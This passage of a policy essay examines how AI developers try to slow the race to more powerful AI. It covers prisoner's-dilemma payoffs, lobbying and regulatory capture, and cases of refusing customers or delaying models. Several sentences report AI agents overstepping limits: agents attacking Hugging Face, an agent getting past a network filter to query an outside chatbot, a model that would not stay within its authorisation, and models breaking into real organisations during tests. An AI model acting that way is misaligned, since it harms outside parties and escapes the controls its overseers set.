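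Officials also listen to people who don't run AI companies. When Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI risk in July 2023, the other two witnesses were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Being heard also doesn't guarantee influence. In January Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected export controls and modest regulation, although Anthropic had pushed hard for them. Alberto noted that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported slowing down after Amodei's September essay, but that President Trump rejected the idea. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

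The White House published a voluntary accord later that month, which by Amodei's account recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Anthropic's standing may have helped, but the accord followed a summer of alarming incidents that might have led to a similar accord anyway.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to influence its rivals directly. In his November essay, Amodei insisted that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the whole industry.

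The mechanism he describes in most detail is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he wrote that many were attracted by some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

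This is plausible, but the evidence is the recollection of the man whose strategy it supports. Mowshowitz liked the mechanism but worried that applicants might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so lead other companies to overestimate how much it mattered. Dubach pointed out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. OpenAI's response to the September essay is a clearer case, because the sequence is public and the practice is specific. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised the same soon afterwards. However, a promise of access is easier to copy than a costly delay.

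In October, after the leak of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted, Amodei and his critics argued about how far ahead a company has to be for this approach to work. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine reasons he doubted the company, including computing deals worth $500 billion, large spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

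*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine costly decisions that he said had made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when Anthropic is at the frontier. He defended the computing deals and the research spending as ordinary business, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the comment about second place and the draft bill.

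In November Amodei qualified his claim, writing that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. This concession implies that the benefit and the harm both grow with the company's lead. A company that accepts this should extend its lead only as long as the extra influence is worth more than the extra acceleration, and there is no reason to assume that this requires being first. The concession also gives some support to Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race.

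Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei was proposing how to slow a race his own company was winning. Karpf did not think the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's fears were genuine. This objection counts against rules that companies write and enforce among themselves, but much less against a company asking for rules that a government enforces.

### Why companies ask for a law

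Last summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI down. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording. Each company is under pressure not to slow down unless the others do, which Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma.

In the simplest version, two developers each decide whether to race or pause. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each pair is company A's payoff.

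| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, although both would get 3 by pausing together.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of t on any company that races. A company that races then gets 4 − t if its rival pauses and 2 − t if its rival also races. If t is less than 1, racing is still better in both cases. A penalty of 0.5, for example, leaves both companies racing with 1.5 each, which makes them poorer without making anyone safer. If t is more than 2, pausing is better in both cases.

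If the penalty t is between 1 and 2, both companies pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, because each company does best by matching the other. Suppose A thinks that B will pause with probability p. Pausing then gives A an average payoff of 3p, while racing gives p(4 − t) + (1 − p)(2 − t), which simplifies to 2p + 2 − t. A should therefore pause if p is greater than 2 − t. Raising the penalty from 1.2 to 1.8 lowers this threshold from 80% to 20%.

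A weak law can fail by setting the penalty too low or by giving companies too little reason to trust each other. Companies respond to the penalty they expect, so a fine of 5 that regulators impose on only one offender in five amounts to a penalty of 1, which gives a company no reason to pause even if it trusts its rival completely. Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, are partly meant to address both problems. By checking what each company does, they would make violations easier to catch and give the other companies grounds for trust.

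The companies might be able to slow down by agreement, without a law, if they faced the same choice repeatedly, because each could threaten to race forever once the other had cheated. A company that cheated would gain 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3), so the threat should work if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. It would fail if one company might soon gain a decisive lead, or if it could cheat in secret. Anthropic raised the second danger in June, when it argued that companies needed a way to verify that rivals had slowed down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The employees also petitioned for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

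Antitrust law is another obstacle. An agreement between competitors to release fewer or weaker products closely resembles a cartel, and Lawfare reported that AI companies fear an investigation if they cooperate even on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation are legal. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out four ways for developers to pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement, on the findings of a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. Only the legal requirement would still bind a company that changed its mind. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in September Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards together without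 waiting for a law, because laws take time.

The prisoner's dilemma supports asking for a law, but that argument depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Someone who believed that the winner of the race might die along with everyone else would not value racing alone at 4. If he valued it at 2.5, he would prefer to pause as long as his rival did, even without a law. He would need reassurance about his rival more than the threat of punishment. So an executive who says that only a law could make him stop is implying that the prize is very large or that the danger is moderate.

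The payoff of 0 for pausing alone also fits a long pause better than a short one. According to Lawfare, Anthropic thought in June that a pause by one company would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. In November it postponed a training run on its own, so its leaders presumably expected a delay of a few weeks to set them back much less than losing their place at the frontier would.

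The game also has only two players, both subject to the same law. An American law would not restrain a Chinese developer, and the faster a foreign rival is catching up, the less American companies gain by pausing together. Amodei therefore combines domestic rules with export controls. A company that dislikes a particular rule can also use competition from China as an excuse to oppose it.

### Exit and voice

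In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied the choice between leaving, which he called "exit", and complaining, which he called "voice". He concluded that competition from trucks had made the poor service on Nigeria's state railway worse. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway because the government covered its losses.

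If the most cautious AI company closed, the industry could lose a well-informed internal critic, and the other companies would hardly suffer. Hirschman thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might really leave, which is a reason for Anthropic to say precisely when it would stop.

Hirschman saw that staying can become a trap when an organisation does harm that even those who leave cannot escape. A member may stay to prevent something worse, and the more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more important it seems to stay. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues let them play the part of official dissenter, which made their objections predictable and easy to ignore. An AI company that warns of catastrophe every few months while releasing better models could end up in much the same position.

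Developers differ from railway customers in two ways. A customer who leaves takes money away from the railway, but a developer that leaves the market gives rivals its customers and some of its staff, so leaving is a weaker form of pressure for developers. However, a developer that stays adds to the race it complains about, while a dissatisfied passenger who stays doesn't make the trains any worse.

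Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two strategies for investors and consumers in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They asked whether people who care at least slightly about others can do more to clean up a harmful company by selling its shares and boycotting its products or by voting as shareholders. If a company with a million equal shareholders could prevent $150 million of harm by giving up $100 million of profit, a shareholder with the deciding vote would lose only $100, so even a slightly unselfish one would vote to prevent the harm. If she sold her shares instead, the price might dip a little and someone less scrupulous would buy them. In their model, voting leads to the socially best result when most investors are slightly unselfish, while selling and boycotting generally do not.

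They doubt exit because others step in, which is the replaceability argument again, and it applies to developers. Their reason for trusting voice applies much less well. Shareholders can order a company to change, but Anthropic has no vote at OpenAI or in Congress and can only persuade. A developer that restrains itself also pays the whole cost, rather than a millionth of it as a shareholder would, so slight unselfishness won't be enough. Lobbying for a law is closer to the shareholder's vote than acting alone is, because the law makes every company share the cost. The model fits best inside Anthropic, where the founders have enough votes to order restraint, although each of them would lose a fortune, unlike the shareholder in the model.

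### How lobbying for safety can serve the company

The argument so far depends on companies asking for good rules, and economists have reasons to doubt that they will. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products and support its prices. The companies gain a great deal and organise to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to have a reason to study the matter, so the industry tends to win.

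Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a testing requirement costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A small developer may have to leave the market. If a large one then makes an extra $80 million a year from the small one's customers, it gains $30 million a year from the rule. In a famous accusation of this kind, which reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large coal companies had agreed on wages that only mechanised mines could afford.

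This can happen even when a company isn't cynical. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, a former federal economist, described laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers quietly supported them too, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and politicians could please both groups.

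The bootleggers' interests usually show in the details of a law. Congress's 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act are a standard example. In practice, they forced new coal-fired power stations to fit expensive scrubbers, even if the stations burned clean coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and producers of dirty coal wanted to keep their customers. A simple limit on pollution would have satisfied the environmentalists but hurt those producers. An AI company can be Baptist and bootlegger at once, with some employees who sincerely want a testing law and others who notice that it would suit the business. A law that both groups support can still be good, so its text deserves more attention than its supporters' motives.

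Some critics in the AI safety movement go further. They think policy work at an AI company is ordinary corporate lobbying and should be treated like the same work at an oil company. Frontier models cost so much that only companies with rich backers can build them, and the backers expect a return. The critics argue that such a company won't keep paying for policy research that hurts its profits. Its managers don't need to censor anyone, because employees with valuable shares learn what not to propose. Yet safety campaigners treat these employees as colleagues, and lawmakers who start from a company's own safety policy let the company decide what the law will address.

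This account is persuasive about incentives, but it is too simple to describe every company. Anthropic's founders control the votes, so investors cannot simply replace them, although the founders still need investors to fund the company's enormous computing costs. If the account is right, no frontier company will keep supporting a rule that seriously hurts it, and outsiders can check that prediction.

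Amodei has answered a milder version of the charge. During an argument in August, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused industries of buying favourable rules. Amodei said that equating regulation with capture was a Silicon Valley oversimplification, and that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). Each description fits some laws, so it makes more sense to judge proposals individually.

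### Three tests of a company's lobbying

In June, Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders should have to test powerful models for four kinds of danger, and that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that failed. Until then he had moderate transparency rules in mind, because he thought lawmakers could not yet tell which safeguards mattered. The June proposal would plainly apply to Anthropic, but a rule changes nothing a company does if the company already meets its requirements. Whether the proposal would constrain Anthropic therefore depends on what the company would have to do differently and whether anyone could punish it for refusing.

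A developer's call for flexible rules is hard to judge. Amodei wrote that when Anthropic gave itself rigid safety requirements, unimportant ones could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. That is a good reason for flexible rules, but a company that wanted weak rules would also give it.

The next question is whether the rule costs the company more than its rivals. Amodei pointed out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two AI safety laws that Anthropic supported, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, which makes them a poor way to crush start-ups. He also denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that a ban on American businesses using them would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights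 Models'*. A company using regulation in the way Stigler described would have wanted to suppress this cheap substitute.

Anthropic's support for export controls does less well on this test. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors, probably do it little harm, and are among the policies Amodei has promoted hardest. He may still be right about them. Although a company gives good evidence of public spirit when it backs a rule that hurts it, backing a rule that helps it is only weak evidence of self-interest, because good safety rules burden careless companies more than careful ones. A law requiring maintenance, for example, has little effect on an airline that already maintains its planes properly.

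The last test is whether the company still supports the rule once it is likely to pass. A company risks almost nothing by supporting a law that has no chance of passing, and it earns a reputation for responsibility. Once the bill has the votes, a company that never wanted it has to find objections, ask for delay or propose something weaker. An honest supporter may also object if legislators have made the bill worse, so observers have to compare the objections with the changes in the text.

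The leaked draft bill shows how hard this can be. It would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a rival federal bill in some respects and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than no law. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic was using a federal safety law to get rid of state laws just as states were becoming serious about AI. A more charitable reader could conclude that it had accepted some preemption to get a federal law at all. Amodei publicly opposed broad preemption in November, after weeks of criticism, but one would expect that whether the company had made a mistake or had been caught trying to get rid of state laws. If Congress offers another safety bill that includes broad preemption, only a company that had made a mistake should be willing to risk losing the bill by opposing the preemption.

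## What happened when developers refused customers or held back models

Developers have turned down customers and held back models several times since 2022. Companies give up more by doing either than by asking for a rule, which requires little of them. The useful facts about each case are what the company gave up, how much that cost, whether a rival filled the gap, and whether rivals or governments changed their behavior afterwards.

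Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger models. TIME wrote that the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He may have delayed the race by those three months, but governments could hardly use the time because they didn't know they had it. ChatGPT's release alarmed regulators far more than Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did.

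### Refusing Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to any company more than 50% owned by businesses from China, Russia or another restricted country, wherever the company operates. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those countries had been getting around an existing ban through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among those that could lose access.

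CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reported that an Anthropic executive put the cost of the restrictions in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic had recently announced revenue of more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5%. In February 2026, when Anthropic was emphasizing its patriotism to the Pentagon, it put the cost at "several hundred million dollars", which sounds larger. Both estimates come from Anthropic itself. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, thought the immediate effect might be modest, because American companies already faced barriers there and many Chinese groups had chosen local models.

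Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek could serve the customers that Anthropic turned away. China's AI industry had grown partly because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there either. Still, customers who took the trouble to get Claude through a foreign subsidiary presumably thought it was better, and so lost something by switching.

Anthropic had a commercial motive for the ban as well as a security one. A competitor can train its own model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through fake accounts. Cook called the ban the first of its kind by a major American AI company and expected people to ask whether others should follow. China's foreign ministry responded with its usual objection to politicising technology and trade.

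### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. By its own account it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. When the Pentagon insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

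Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. Amodei thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he considered today's AI too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove.

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the company supported all other lawful national security uses. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Formal notices followed on 4 March. They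 stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic reads them as allowing its use in the contractors' other business. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the Pentagon at nominal cost until it had moved to a replacement.

The cost of the refusal to Anthropic is hard to establish. The company has claimed billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and in its share prospectus it warned only that it "may experience material revenue losses", as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. These statements are compatible if most of the damage came from contractors and other businesses that dropped Claude to stay on good terms with the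 government. However, Anthropic has a reason to emphasise its losses when suing over the blacklisting and to play them down when selling shares. The refusal didn't cripple the company, whose revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, by Mowshowitz's figures. The public also downloaded Claude's app in large numbers after the dispute.

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it had much the same two limits. Critics replied that it allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law to rule out the rest. Three days later Altman conceded OpenAI had rushed and the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company and the Pentagon then agreed on new wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. Altman also said military intelligence agencies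 such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement before using OpenAI's models.

A rival formally replaced Anthropic almost at once, but moving the Pentagon's work off Claude took longer. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June, about fifteen weeks later, the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows.

The revised OpenAI contract is some of the best evidence that one company's refusal can improve the terms a rival agrees to. Without Anthropic's example, few people would have known which clauses to look for. But the revision followed a public outcry, and outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon interprets the wording. Oddly, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that at least resembled those it had rejected from Anthropic. Perhaps it cared less about the two uses than about whether a supplier could forbid them, or perhaps the quarrel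 had become personal.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, took roughly the second view. In August she struck down one of the two designations and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

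The other designation rests on a different procurement law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

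Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the Trump administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians are among the company's supporters. A think tank aligned with Trump supports the Pentagon and cites Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

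Warning of catastrophe can hurt a developer, since opponents can use the warnings in court. The ruling also gives other developers a reason not to copy Anthropic. If it stands, any company that builds limits into a model and enforces them against the Pentagon risks losing defence work, including work that its customers do.

### Selling nothing

Safe Superintelligence has never had customers. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Investors will evidently fund a famous scientist like Sutskever to do research with no product, but his company has raised only about a fiftieth as much as Anthropic.

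In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the difference in research between his company and others was smaller than it looked, because the others spend much of their money on serving customers. His company still had nothing on sale, but he had become less attached to going straight to superintelligence, partly because the work might take longer than he had hoped and partly because he saw value in letting people encounter powerful AI and adjust to it. Other developers make a similar argument for releasing their models. One of his two co-founders, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta that summer, after Meta tried to buy the company.

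The company never released a product, so rivals had none to replace, and the large developers haven't copied its approach. The approach avoids much of the commercial pressure to release quickly. However, a company with no customers gives outsiders little to test, so they can't tell whether its models are safer than anyone else's, or even near the frontier.

### Mythos and other restricted releases

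Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. It gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. It also offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

How much revenue Anthropic gave up is unclear. Mythos was expensive to run, and by Amodei's account demand for Claude in early 2026 had far outgrown the computing capacity he had planned for, so the company might have struggled to serve everyone even without the restriction. The restriction also didn't last long. By June, Anthropic was supplying customers with two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

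That month the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on both models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to ensure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The government had taken frontier models off the market without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But the order covered only one company's models, and the administration was already fighting that company, so the order did nothing to slow other developers.

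OpenAI had a comparably worrying model within five months. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had started treating a model as a high cyber risk in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, so it might have restricted Astra anyway, even though the decision looks like imitation of Anthropic.

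Google also limited access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It then rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei. A few weeks of restricted access can leave time for safety testing, but companies also restrict access when they are short of capacity or want to fix bugs, so such a launch is not necessarily a sacrifice.

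Mythos had the clearest effect on government of any model in these cases, prompting the White House to start acting as a gatekeeper for new models. But officials were reacting to what Mythos could do, and might have reacted just as strongly if Anthropic had sold it, as regulators did to ChatGPT. By holding it back, Anthropic at least gave defenders a head start.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

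OpenAI slowed down repeatedly after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing that involved tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

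Lotz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. It was probably bearable, since OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in March.

Anthropic benefited from OpenAI's pause. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent got past the filter, and by the end of the month the model led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several measures of capability. Customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra could buy it from the developer best known for urging restraint. This is awkward for the idea of a race to the top, although Anthropic could reply that OpenAI had paused because of its own failures, and that a competitor can't be expected to stop every time another company has an accident.

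Anthropic had accidents too. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The companies may have been following one another, but they had also had similar scares at about the same time, which would explain the pauses equally well.

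These pauses show that a large developer can stop training for weeks and survive. They are weaker evidence of how much revenue a company would sacrifice for safety, because the developers also had commercial reasons to pause. No business customer wants an agent that exceeds its authority, and an attack on another company invites lawsuits and investigations.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and the delay will be longer if the company's safety work isn't ready by January. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and some launches have slipped, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

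Anthropic also took staff off other work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes new, tightly restricted computing clusters meant to make the most sensitive models harder to steal. The company also claims to have found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Much of this protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so a purely commercial company might have done some of it, but it probably wouldn't have delayed its next model to do so.

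Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If the leading American companies are about three months apart, six weeks is half of a typical lead. It is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts six to 12 months behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. Six weeks in late 2026 may therefore bring as much progress as twelve weeks at the earlier pace.

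Anthropic, however, continued smaller-scale research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that this would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Researchers often test an idea on small models before using it in a large one, so the January run may start with better methods than the November run would have had. The delay in capability could then be three or four weeks instead of six, but nobody outside the company can tell. Nobody can yet measure the lost revenue either, because most of it would come only when the new model reached customers late. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't panic, although a single day's price also reflects a lot of other news.

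Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, except in safety research. The wait is meant to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, and to give them time to study the new model.

The effect so far must be small. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every four months, the rule would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for about 12% of the time, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. Amodei described the wait as an experiment that might grow longer. He wants a law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, several times as long as his own company has accepted.

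Google continued to release models. The last of its four new ones, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, the month in which Anthropic had planned to start training. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent progress. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their response was sympathetic, but it didn't include a matching delay. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to respond, so it is too soon to conclude that none will match the delay.

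### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's published rules probably didn't oblige it to delay anything in November. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

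Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that tests were worse than expected at showing when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models.

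Critics answered that such a promise is meant to hold even when keeping it becomes difficult. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about stopping alone is serious and follows from the prisoner's dilemma. But it was just as good in 2023, when the company made the pledge and won credit for it. By 2026 the models were much closer to the point where the pledge would take effect. Governments' failure to act is a better excuse, since Anthropic had hoped they would turn policies like its own into law. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic therefore moved towards OpenAI's position on this question, which is the reverse of what a race to the top should produce.

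Three days after the new policy took effect, the same company accepted being blacklisted rather than drop two limits on military use. The difference may be that the military limits were narrow and easy to state, whereas the pledge to pause depended on disputed measurements and could have stopped the whole business. If so, outsiders should put more trust in specific promises with limited consequences for the business than in a general promise to stop.

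The November delay complicates this, because Anthropic did hold back without a large lead. It may be more willing to slow down than its policy requires. But a company that delays voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Mowshowitz, reading Anthropic's share prospectus in October, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning isn't an admission that Anthropic expects this to happen, but the race to the top depends on other developers adopting such measures.

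### How much the cases can prove

No frontier company has closed for the sake of safety. Companies have so far given up contracts, a fairly small share of sales, or some weeks of work, and we can't estimate the effects of Anthropic or OpenAI shutting down simply by scaling these up. A rival that can easily take on a $200 million contract may not be able to serve all of another company's customers, and governments might respond to a closure even though they ignored a six-week delay.

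There are also few cases, and they are far from independent. Most happened in 2026, under one American administration and amid the same run of incidents, and several involve Anthropic. They include only restraint that somebody made public. A developer might abandon a dangerous experiment and never mention it, or might publicise a delay that it needed for technical reasons. Most of the cost estimates come from the companies, so they indicate an order of magnitude at most.

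The cases are better evidence about how easily a developer can be replaced. When a company refused a customer, the customer could usually find a substitute quickly, and when a company held back a model, competitors generally kept releasing theirs.

| Case | What the company gave up | Cost | Did a rival fill the gap? | Did rivals or governments change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | An early chatbot launch | Probably billions of dollars, by TIME's estimate | Yes, OpenAI in about three months | No; ChatGPT's release alarmed regulators |
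| Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Sales to companies with majority owners in restricted countries | Hundreds of millions of dollars, by Anthropic's account | Chinese developers offered substitutes | No clear change |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Military work without two limits on use | Billions in lost business, by Anthropic's account; government sales were under 1% of revenue | OpenAI signed within hours; most of the switch took months | OpenAI tightened its contract; the government blacklisted Anthropic |
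| Safe Superintelligence, from 2024 | All product revenue | Far less money than rivals have | Does not apply | Large developers did not copy it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General sale of its strongest model | Unknown; up to $100 million in free usage | OpenAI had a comparably worrying model within five months | The White House became a gatekeeper; OpenAI restricted Astra, perhaps independently |
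| OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Weeks of training and an October release | Unknown | Yes, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | Others also paused, after similar incidents |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Wide access at launch | Unknown, probably small | Rivals already had models on sale | No clear change |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026–27 | At least six weeks of pretraining, some releases, and staff time | Too early to measure | Google kept releasing models | OpenAI proposed shared limits but no matching delay |

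## What developers asked of lawmakers, and what they got

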